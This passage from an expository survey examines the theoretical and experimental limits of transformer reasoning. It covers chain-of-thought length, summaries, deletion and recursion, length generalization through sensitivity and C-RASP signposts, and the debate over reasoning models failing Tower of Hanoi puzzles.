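The theorem has problems even for a single pass. Two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so a prompt that contains them has at least 2n² tokens. One pass over it takes at least 4n⁴·d operations by Sikka and Sikka's formula, more than the n³ the schoolbook method needs. Each entry of the product is a sum of n products, which a shallow circuit can compute if the entries are short enough. A transformer could in principle write the product one entry at a time, with no other intermediate steps.

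The theorem also sets no minimum input size. With a 17-token prompt, n is at most 16, so n³ is no more than 4,096. Sikka and Sikka further claim that a model cannot count the strings of length k over n tokens, but the answer is just nᵏ.

In yonkeltron's forum thread on *Hallucination Stations*, a user called hwayne makes the main objection by analogy with a processor, which does a constant amount of work per clock cycle but can still sort a list because sorting takes many cycles. hwayne also objects that the argument about agents confuses solving a problem with checking a solution. NP-complete problems are, as far as anyone knows, hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check.

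The second objection defeats the general argument about checking but not the salesperson example. Checking that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres takes a few additions, but there is no known polynomial-time method for checking that no shorter route exists. Finding the shortest route still doesn't require comparing them all. An exact algorithm from 1962 takes on the order of n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 4 × 10⁸ for 20 cities. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so for large n the task is impractical for any computer using known methods, not just for a language model.

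The promised analysis of reasoning models does not seem to have appeared. Sikka and Sikka last revised their paper on 15 July 2025, five days after its first version. In *'AI super-users seeing productivity gains'*, Padmanabhan (2026) reports that Vishal Sikka later described how one person used AI coding tools to rebuild, in two weeks, a large online service that had taken 15 engineers nine months. The anecdote fits poorly with the idea that such systems fail at anything complicated, though it is about programming and is not a defence of the theorem.

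### Long computations in a limited context

A plain chain of thought keeps every step in the context, including steps the model no longer needs. Counting from 0 to 2⁴⁰ requires remembering only 40 bits at a time but takes over a trillion steps. At one token per step, a chain would fill a million-token context window before finishing a millionth of the count.

Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds imply that a model whose input and chain must fit into S tokens cannot solve any problem that takes much more than S² machine steps. A plain chain therefore uses its memory far less efficiently than a Turing machine, which with S cells of tape can run for a number of steps exponential in S without repeating a configuration.

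One remedy is for the model to work for a while, write a summary of where it is, and then continue with only the summary in its context. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine this way. If the machine takes t steps and uses s cells, the transformer writes O(t) tokens in total, plus a number proportional to the input length, but never has more than O(s) in its context. Each summary contains the tape's contents, the machine's state and the positions of its heads. The model's depth and width need to grow only with the logarithm of the memory limit, whereas in their construction without summaries, depth and width grow with the logarithm of the time limit.

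How often the model summarises affects both the context it needs and the total number of tokens. Suppose a summary takes 1,000 tokens and the machine runs for a billion steps. Summarising every 1,000 steps keeps the context to about 3,000 tokens and doubles the total to two billion. Summarising after every step would take about a trillion tokens, and summarising every million steps would require a context of over a million tokens.

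Shorter contexts also reduce the computation needed for attention. In this example, a plain chain would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons per attention head, while the chain with a summary every 1,000 steps needs about 4 × 10¹².

Brösamle and Eckstein also tested summaries on Sudoku, using the same search procedure as in their experiments with plain chains. The model wrote 512 tokens between summaries. A six-layer model learned the procedure well, although plain-chain models of that size had failed on long searches. A 12-layer model trained only on puzzles whose plain chains had at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which required between one and nine million tokens.

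The 92 solved puzzles therefore contain at least 92 million tokens without a fatal mistake. This reliability is impressive, but Sudoku suits the method unusually well. A harder puzzle takes more steps but no more memory, so each segment looks much like those in training. If a task required the summary to grow with n, the model would also have to handle longer segments than it had seen.

Another method deletes working that is no longer needed. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) train a model to write markers where a subtask starts, where its result starts, and where the result ends. When the model writes the third marker, the software deletes the working and the markers but keeps the result. Subtasks can contain further subtasks. For example, a model searching for a solution to a logical formula can try x₁ = true, find no solution, and keep only that conclusion before trying x₁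 = false.

In theory, deleting finished work uses as few tokens as summarising, with O(t) in total and O(s) in the context. In practice, it reduced the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649 on ten-variable quantified formulas, which add "for all" and "there exists" to ordinary logical formulas. Small transformers that deleted finished work were right on 100% of these formulas, compared with 73% for models with a plain chain. On 3-SAT with ten variables, the scores were 100% and 50%, the latter no better than guessing. A model with 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens also solved 97% of Einstein's puzzles, in which clues determine the owners and features of five houses.

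Deleting tokens does not reduce how many the model has to write. A search through 2ⁿ assignments still takes exponentially many tokens, even if only a few are visible at once.

### Recursive calls

In PENCIL, unfinished work from the main task stays in the context while the model works on a subtask. Yang, Srebro and Li instead give each subtask a separate context. When the model writes a call, the software stores the current context and starts a new run of the same model with only the subtask. When this run returns an answer, the software restores the earlier context and adds the answer. Each run can make further calls, to any depth.

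Yang, Srebro and Li prove that with a context of S tokens, where S is at least the input length, this method can solve every problem that takes 2^O(S) steps. A table of a Turing machine's computation, with a row for each time step and a column for each tape cell, shows how so little context can be enough. Each entry contains the cell's symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. It depends on only three entries in the row above, those for the same cell and its two neighbours.

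To find one entry, the model calls itself for each of the three entries it depends on. Each of those calls makes three more, until the calls reach the first row, which contains the input. Each call's context needs to hold only the input, a row number, a column number and up to three answers. The row number has only about 40 bits even for a trillion steps.

Yang, Srebro and Li's theorem limits how much text the model has to process at once, but it does not make exponentially long computations practical. The software may have to store as many suspended contexts as there are rows. Without a record of earlier answers, the number of calls also triples with each row, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 steps. They acknowledge both problems and note that storing answers can reduce the repetition, though their basic model does not do this.

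The methods differ in what they can solve with a context of polynomial length. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, includes all of NP.

| Method | What the model sees | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | The input and every earlier step | P |
| Summaries or deletion | The current state of the work | PSPACE |
| Recursion to a fixed depth | The current subtask | PSPACE |
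| Recursion to any depth | The current subtask | EXPTIME |

No other way of managing a single context can go beyond PSPACE, and neither can recursion to a fixed depth. Most theorists believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE. With any method, the context must be at least as long as the text the model has to read for the current subtask, so recursion alone does not make it possible to find one fact in a very long document with a short context.

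Yang, Srebro and Li compared three methods on 4 × 4 Go positions. They trained transformers with 3.18 million parameters each to reproduce an exact solver's search.

| Method | Correct searches, lengths as in training | Correct searches, longer than in training | Longest context, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

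In these scores, a search counts as correct only if the model reproduces it exactly. On positions with the same search lengths as in training, all three methods named the right winner over 96% of the time. But when the researchers also required the written search to be a valid proof, the scores were 81.6% for plain chains, 90.6% for PENCIL and 96.9% for recursive calls. A model can therefore often guess the winner of a small game without searching properly.

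They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters to solve SAT puzzles with recursive calls. It answered 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones correctly, and the hard ones were longer than any in its training. Qwen3-235B scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4%. This comparison is weaker evidence about recursion than the one on Go, because the small model was trained on a solver's written searches, while the large one was only prompted. The 64% is also based on only 100 puzzles, and guessing would score 50%.

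In recursive reasoning, deleting a subtask's working prevents errors in it from misleading the model later. But if the subtask returns a wrong answer, the model no longer has the working that might have revealed the error.

### Writing and running a program

Many language models can write a program and have ordinary software run it, so the computation takes place outside the transformer. For three thousand cup shuffles, the model can write a short loop that reads the list of shuffles and applies them one at a time. The program is just as short for three million. If the list is already in a file, the model doesn't have to copy it.

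The 20-city route problem becomes manageable in the same way, since an ordinary computer can carry out 4 × 10⁸ simple steps within seconds. A program can also check a model's work, such as a matrix product or a claimed solution to a formula. This check does not require a second language model, so the limits of a single pass do not affect it.

Yang, Srebro and Li treat tools as black boxes whose internal work does not count towards the model's context. If each tool needs at most exponential time and linear memory in the context length L, the whole system still cannot solve problems that require more than 2^O(L) steps. With a more powerful tool, the system can solve more, but the additional power comes from the tool.

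The general limits of computers still apply. The halting problem is undecidable, so the model cannot always tell whether its own program will stop, and the software needs a time limit. NP-hard problems also remain hard on a faster machine.

When a model can execute code, it has to understand the task, choose a suitable algorithm and write it without errors. A high score on a formal task is then good evidence of this ability, but it does not show that the transformer could carry out the procedure itself.

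### Hard families and single problems

Undecidability and NP-hardness are properties of problems with infinitely many inputs, so they do not imply that a model must fail on any particular input. For any single yes-or-no question, a trivial program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which answer is right.

Instances of the same size can also differ greatly in difficulty. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest in practice at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and Yang and colleagues deliberately tested at a ratio of 4.3. Formulas with far fewer clauses per variable are usually easy to solve, though 3-SAT is still NP-complete in general.

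*LLM Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring difficulty by experiment, because worst-case running time alone poorly predicts how many tokens models use. The method plots a model's accuracy on a task against the number of tokens it may write. It then measures difficulty as an area bounded by this curve, which is larger when the model needs more tokens to be accurate. The study ranked twelve algorithmic tasks this way for five models. Unlike a complexity class, which describes how the resources needed by the best possible algorithm grow with input size, this measure describes particular models at particular sizes.

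A limit on solving a whole family of problems need not prevent a model from solving one of them. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. But AI systems needed to prove only one statement to settle how the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size, a result that Aaronson reported in November 2026.

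## Do models learn procedures that work beyond their training lengths?

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on some examples. The resulting weights can work only on inputs like those examples. Length generalization means staying correct on inputs or chains longer than any in training.

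Parity, for example, is in TC0, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes it in a single pass at every length. They also found that training did not reach such a solution in practice. Other researchers have repeatedly trained transformers on short strings and seen them fail on longer ones. Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

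### Why long parities are hard to learn

A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For n-bit inputs, it is n for parity but only 1 for reporting the first bit. For majority it is about √n, because a single bit matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

High sensitivity is hard for a transformer to achieve because attention averages over positions. If attention is spread evenly over 1,000 bits, flipping one changes the average by about a thousandth, yet to compute parity, the transformer has to reverse its answer in response to this small change. Layer normalisation can amplify the change, since it rescales a vector to a fixed length however small the differences between its entries. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer computing parity needs larger weights or more amplification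 as the input gets longer.

This amplification makes the network fragile. Let T_θ(x) be the output of a transformer with weights θ, where 1 means even and −1 means odd, and let Δ be a random change to the weights of size ρ. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the average of

(T_θ₊Δ(x) − T_θ(x))²

over all strings x and all changes Δ of that size. For a transformer that computes parity, they prove that the sharpness on very long strings stays close to 1, however small ρ is, provided the vectors are large enough. A model that always output 0, halfway between the two answers, would also be off by 1. So even a tiny error in the weights ruins the answer once the string is long enough. Correct weights exist, but almost all their close neighbours are wrong, a situation known as a sharp minimum.

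Training on short strings always leaves some small error in the weights, which is harmless at the training length but can make the model fail on longer strings.

In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and hardly changed for majority. During training on 25-bit strings, the models' error dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped. The theorem describes the neighbourhood of a solution, not the path that training takes. It covers only encoders and gives no length at which a particular model should fail.

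A chain of thought removes this obstacle. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, every new token depends on just two others, the previous parity and the next bit, so each step has sensitivity at most 2 for any n. The same reasoning applies to any finite automaton, including the one that tracks A5 shuffles. When Hahn and Rofin trained a model to write these parities, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of about 300. But the model still has to learn which steps to write and how to find the next bit in a long input.

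### Learning from complete chains

If the training data contain every step, even very simple models can learn complicated functions. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, considers linear predictors, which give each earlier token a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold. A linear predictor cannot compute the parity of two bits x₁ and x₂ directly. It can if it first writes a token a that is 1 when both bits are 1:

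a = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and the parity is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2a ≥ 1.

Each line is a linear rule, which is easy to learn from examples. Any computation by a Turing machine can be broken down into such rules, with one token for each. Malach uses this to prove that a linear predictor can learn any efficiently computable function from a suitable set of written chains.

Someone has to supply the chains for training, which usually means already having a program for the task. Malach's predictor also has separate weights for each position in the chain, so the theorem does not cover longer inputs. In an experiment, a network without attention trained on written-out multiplications of four-digit numbers and then multiplied 96.9% of unseen four-digit pairs correctly, but this does not show whether it could multiply longer numbers.

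Here too, shorter chains are harder to learn. If each token combines k bits of a parity, the amount of training that gradient-based methods need to learn that step grows exponentially with k.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study a version of parity in which the model must learn from examples which k of the d input bits count. With d = 64 and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets. The parities of any two different sets are uncorrelated on random strings, so the gradient is almost the same whichever set is right, and small errors in the gradient can hide the difference. Kim and Suzuki prove that gradient methods need many steps if training uses only final answers. The proof allows the errors in the gradient to be worst-case.

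Intermediate parities make the search easy. Each token in the chain is the parity of two earlier bits or tokens, arranged as a tree, so there are at most 4,371 possible pairs for each token. If bits are written as 1 and −1, the product of a token and its correct pair is always 1, while the product with a wrong pair averages close to 0. A single gradient update can pick out the correct pairs if training uses teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one.

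Kim and Suzuki also prove a result without teacher forcing, where the model has to build on its own steps even when they are wrong. They therefore add a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones carry useful information. The model learns the tree one level at a time, in log₂ k updates (five for k = 32). But its training targets still include every intermediate parity.

They confirmed the difference in experiments with 100,000 strings of 64 bits. One model generated a chain but had only the final answer as its target, and it never did better than guessing. A model with intermediate targets but neither teacher forcing nor the filter also failed to predict the answer, but adding either one made it succeed. Training had to find only which positions to read, because the feed-forward part of this one-layer transformer could compute the parity of two bits from the start.

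Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, look for a general measure of what training can find. They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, provide a usable amount of information about the answer. In their main example, the cycle task, the 2n nodes of a directed graph form either one cycle or two cycles of n nodes each, and the model must decide whether two given nodes are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n.

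Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if this number stays constant as the input grows. They prove that training fails on one variant of the cycle task. In experiments, a model with 10 million parameters could not learn the original task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7, a graph of only 14 nodes.

The globality barrier is different from sensitivity. It explains why the parity of an unknown half of the bits is hard, but not why long strings cause trouble for the parity of a whole string, since the token counts already determine that answer.

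Letting a model write a chain of thought does not help unless training also provides the steps. Abbe and colleagues prove that the barrier remains when the model can write a chain of polynomial length but is trained only on the answer. If the training chains follow the cycle node by node, each step depends on only about three tokens, and models learn the task easily.

What models learn may still depend on the length of the chain. On graphs with 24 nodes, a model trained on walks of 6 steps was perfect at that length but failed at 12. Abbe and colleagues solved this by giving the model only the question and its latest state, so that every step looked like one from training. With this format, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits worked on 50 to 55 bits. For addition, the range increased from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 to 26 with a less natural number format. The Sudoku models of Brösamle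 and Eckstein, which replaced old steps with summaries, extended much further for the same reason.

### Are final answers enough?

Learning theorists separate the data a learner receives from what it has to reproduce. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) defines end-to-end learning, where the examples contain only inputs and final answers, and compares it with learning from whole chains of thought. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes learning to give the right answer from learning to reproduce the whole chain. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) notes that these two goals can require different numbers of examples.

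If secure encryption is possible, no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and final answers alone. A computer can encrypt a message quickly, but examples of messages and their encrypted versions do not reveal a good cipher's key. Training on final answers alone can therefore be enough only for some tasks or under favourable conditions.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) identifies one such condition. Its graphs consist of two separate paths with n nodes each. The model starts at a given node, writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either path, and earns a reward if that is the end of the path it started on. The reward does not depend on the intermediate nodes.

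They prove that a one-layer transformer with simplified attention learns to follow the path node by node if enough training examples start near the end of the path. It then also succeeds from starting points further from the end than any in training. Without these easy examples, its behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially many training steps.

The easy examples matter because the reward has to depend on individual steps. If a model starts far away and moves at random, it reaches either end about equally often, whatever its first move was. If it starts one step from the end, a single correct move earns the reward. This also fits the negative result of Abbe and colleagues, since every instance of their cycle task is hard. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that experiments with Qwen models on mathematical problems support their conclusion about easy examples.

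A model can also start reinforcement learning with some ability to write steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), the first stage of training uses many parity examples without steps and a few with them. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers. The model is right more often when it writes the steps first than when it guesses immediately, so rewarding correct answers also reinforces writing the steps.

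He et al. also trained their A5 models on written chains for 3,000 steps before applying reinforcement learning. When this first stage brought accuracy to 1, every sample earned the same reward, so reinforcement learning changed nothing. The same problem arises if every sample fails. Rewards for final answers seem to work best when a model already sometimes succeeds by a method worth reinforcing.

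### C-RASP and the idealised learner

Most of these theorems concern a fixed input size. To study length generalization, theorists use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then compare or add the counts. For example, a program can check whether there have been more ones than zeros so far. One count can depend on another, and an extended version can also refer to nearby positions, such as the previous token. C-RASP cannot express parity because its programs cannot test whether a count is even.

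*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) connects such programs to an idealised learner. For each n, the learner is given every input up to length n and chooses a transformer that makes no mistakes on them and is otherwise as simple as possible. Simplicity here means, among other things, that the effect of one position on another depends only on the distance between them and disappears beyond some distance. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer also works on much longer inputs.

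*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) extends this theory to chains of thought. The program now determines the next token of the chain, and the learner sees all partial chains up to length n.

A suitable chain format makes parity possible in this setting. On the input 1101, the program writes E O E O, where E means even and O means odd. It starts with E and alternates until it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input, and the last letter is the answer. The program only has to compare two counts. The more obvious chain, O E E O, records the parity after every bit, but to write it the model must find the bit that belongs to each step.

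### Why a fixed vocabulary keeps the chain inside TC0

Kraus and colleagues prove that C-RASP programs with a chain of thought and a fixed vocabulary can decide only problems in TC0, however long the chain is. If length generalization is not required, chains of polynomial length are enough to solve every problem in P.

The reason is that very little information passes from the input to the chain. A program has a fixed number of counts, c. When the chain begins, each count has a value between 0 and n, and tokens written later can only add to it. The input affects the chain only through these values and a few counts at the input's last positions, so the chain has only polynomially many possible starting points, about (n + 1)ᶜ. A shallow circuit can therefore avoid simulating the chain by computing the counts and looking up the final answer in a table with one row for each starting point.

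This limit is compatible with a theorem of Jiang and colleagues, who showed that C-RASP chains can carry out any computation on inputs that use only one letter. There is only one such input of each length, and a circuit family can store a separate answer for every length. The limit does matter for inputs with more letters. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the idealised learner cannot find a chain for A5 shuffles that works at all lengths. The experiments of Li and colleagues do not contradict this, because they trained a new model for each length.

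The difficulty comes from two operations, copying a string and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. When copying, a model can find its place in the string by searching for the last few tokens it wrote, but if the string contains repetitions, several places match. When the model searches for the latest value, all the earlier values match equally well. The most recent one may be arbitrarily far back, and the model can measure distance only over short ranges.

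### Signposts and value changes

Kraus and colleagues overcome both problems by changing what the chain contains. They place a unique label, called a signpost token, after each input symbol, so a model can find a tape cell by matching its label instead of calculating its position. When a value changes, the chain records both the old and new values, for example 0→1.

The parity machine from the earlier example shows how this works. It reads the tape 1110, replaces each bit with the parity so far, and finally steps back to read cell 4. With signposts c1 to c4, the input is 1 c1 1 c2 1 c3 0 c4. For each machine step, the chain contains four tokens, namely the state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator and the change:

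| Step | State | Cell | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | c1 | Keep |
| 2 | Odd | c2 | 1→0 |
| 3 | Even | c3 | Keep |
| 4 | Odd | c4 | 0→1 |
| 5 | Odd | c5 | Keep |
| 6 | Report | c4 | Keep |

At step 6, the model needs the current symbol in cell 4. For each symbol it computes

balance = 1 if the cell started with this symbol, otherwise 0, + changes to the symbol − changes away from it.

Cell 4 started with 0 and has one recorded change, 0→1. The balance is 1 − 1 = 0 for the symbol 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 for the symbol 1, so the cell now contains 1. The order of the changes does not matter. After 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, for example, the balance for the symbol 1 would be 2 − 1 = 1.

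If the record held only the written values, counting them would not be enough to determine a cell's current value. If a cell starts with 0, writing 0 and then 1 leaves it at 1, while writing 1 and then 0 leaves it at 0, yet both records contain one 0 and one 1. Recording changes instead gives "keep, 0→1" and "0→1, 1→0", which have different counts.

Kraus and colleagues prove that the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine in this way, with a chain whose length is proportional to the input length plus the number of machine steps. The TC0 limit does not apply because the set of signposts grows with the input, so the model can keep separate counts for every cell. The limit would still apply if the signposts were written as ordinary multi-digit numbers, since the ten digits are a fixed vocabulary.

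Training cannot include infinitely many labels, so Kraus and colleagues start the labels of each training example at a random point in a long list. Short examples can then cover all the labels needed for longer tests. A real model's context window is limited, and a set of labels half the size of the window is enough to fill it.

### Tests on trained and prompted models

They trained small models with 25 million parameters on parity, evaluating logical formulas, and tracking five objects through a series of swaps (S5). The training examples had lengths up to 30, and the test examples had lengths up to 60.

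| Task | Ordinary chain | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Failed on longer strings | Value changes worked up to twice the training length |
| Logical formulas | Weaker on longer formulas | Signposts brought a marked improvement |
| S5 | Weaker on longer lists | Signposts worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved this further |

In a variant of the swapping task with only two kinds of object, signposts and recording value changes helped with different errors. The same objects recur constantly in the chain, which makes the latest value harder to find. Signposts greatly reduced copying errors. On long lists, most of the remaining errors came from updating the objects' positions wrongly, but these errors stayed rare when the chain recorded value changes.

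These results probably overstate how reliably the method works. Kraus and colleagues report the best three training runs for each format, chosen using a validation set that included longer inputs. For S5 with training lengths of up to 50, only one run generalised. For logical formulas, the signposts in the input also specify the order of evaluation and which earlier results each operation needs, so whoever prepares the input has already solved part of the problem.

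The researchers also prompted three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B) with five worked examples per prompt, using ordinary numbers as signposts. On problems of length 10 to 30, signposts generally improved accuracy on both formulas and S5, especially on the longer problems. Without signposts, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they failed to follow the instructions.

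In another test, the three models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any steps. All three did much better when comments in the program recorded each change in a variable's value, such as "1 -> 0". None of them is a reasoning model, so the tests don't show how much such formats help models that have learned to write long chains of thought.

### From the idealised learner to large reasoning models

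For a problem outside TC0, the negative theorem guarantees only that, for infinitely many training lengths n, the idealised learner fails at some greater length. That greater length could be far beyond any context window. The positive theorem is also limited, because it does not specify how long the training examples must be.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, address this problem for models that answer without a chain of thought. They call C-RASP the most predictive theory of length generalization they know of, but point to a case where its prediction fails. If a string may contain at most k ones, a C-RASP program can compute its parity by checking each possible count, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalize to longer strings, but in experiments they do not, even for k = 50.

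Zetzsche and colleagues propose the amount of data as the explanation. They prove that, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, a number of examples exponential in the size of the program is enough. The program for this parity task grows with k, so the bound is exponential in k. A program that checks whether there are more than k ones needs only about log k symbols, which gives a bound polynomial in k, and models did generalise much better on this task. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the parity task needs that many examples. Still, when a program is long, its existence seems to be a poor guide to whether models will generalise.

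Real training also differs from the theory's idealised learner. The evidence on this point is more favourable to the theory, because *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) analyses gradient descent itself. However, Kraus and colleagues point out that its result for tracking permutations also relies on a growing set of labels, one for each step.

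Reinforcement learning could in principle find formats that nobody put into the training data. Ran-Milo and colleagues' success on longer paths is not a counterexample to the TC0 limit, even though their task is outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ. Every node in their graphs has its own token, which serves as a signpost, so the vocabulary grows with the graph. No node changes its value, and the longer paths in their theorem are in graphs of the same size as those in training.

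Large reasoning models fall between these cases. Their vocabulary is fixed but large enough to label many positions, and their training text includes numbered lists and records of changes. Rewarding correct answers could strengthen the habits of labelling positions and recording changes, if these make long chains more reliable. Kraus and colleagues did not test this, because they trained their models only to imitate written chains. Their theorem is therefore better evidence about which chain formats are likely to generalise than about the length at which a particular reasoning model will fail.

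## Why do reasoning models make mistakes on long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi?

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. A player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Each move is easy to work out. If the disks are numbered from smallest to largest, the position of the rightmost 1 in the move's binary number, counting from the right, gives the disk to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, so disk 3 moves. The theory of chains of thought does not rule out a transformer writing out 255 such moves, but the reasoning models of early 2025 failed at about eight disks.

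### Apple's experiments

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported this failure and tested three other puzzles:

- Checker Jumping: n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a row with one empty cell, by stepping forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
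- Blocks World: the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. It also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the team took 25 samples from each model for each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal.

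On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds of model scored close to zero. On easy puzzles, Claude's chains of thought often reached the right solution early and then went on to wrong ones. On harder puzzles the right solution appeared late, and beyond a certain size it didn't appear at all. The chains grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then became shorter near the size where accuracy fell to almost zero, although most were far below the token limit.

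On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect at five disks, and the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. The first wrong move came early, typically around move 40 to 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have fundamental difficulties with exact computation.

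### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments measured the wrong thing. A complete list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Models also cut long answers short, and one wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

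Neither point explains a failure at eight disks, where the whole list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop too soon because they misjudge how much they can write. That could explain an incomplete list, but not a wrong move near the start. Shojaee and colleagues left out puzzles with more than 12 disks in a later version of their paper, and the collapse remained.

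Lawsen correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the original experiment had counted failures on impossible tasks. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases but noted that most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so this shows that the models can reproduce its algorithm. But Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test whether models can carry out the algorithm themselves.

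Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. In ten trials per puzzle size, the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble with four disks or more. The two copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

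The same model did very well on solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 moves. This version has a simple repeating solution, in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three. So the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard different puzzles are, as Shojaee and colleagues also found.

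*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to remember the position. Software blocked illegal moves and showed the model the new position after each move. Performance collapsed at fewer disks than when the model wrote the whole solution at once, and the model often got stuck in loops. However, this part of the study is weak evidence about reasoning models because it used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning and DeepSeek V3.1, with a single run per setting.

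### How small errors add up

A single mistake makes the solution wrong, as with a long list of cup shuffles. If a model gets each of L moves right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole solution is right with probability pᴸ.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
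| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each additional disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy drops steeply as disks are added, even if the model is equally reliable on every move. For the same reason, a tenfold reduction in the error rate per move lets the model solve puzzles with only about three more disks.

Assuming that mistakes are independent can make the predicted success rate too low or too high. If a model corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its accuracy per move rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, and its success rate on ten disks rises from 36% to 90%. But a mistake can also make further mistakes more likely, because the model reads its own earlier output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls this self-conditioning and uses it to explain why accuracy falls over long tasks.

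The error rate per move must be higher on larger puzzles, because a constant rate doesn't fit Apple's results. A first mistake at around move 45 suggests an error rate of roughly 2% per move. At that rate, a model would finish the 255 moves of an eight-disk puzzle correctly only 0.6% of the time, which matches the collapse at that size. But it would also solve only 53% of five-disk puzzles, and Claude solved nearly all of them.

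To test whether random choice of tokens causes the errors, Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always write the most likely token. It then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random choices it still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but errors could still compound over many steps because a model's most likely token can also be wrong.

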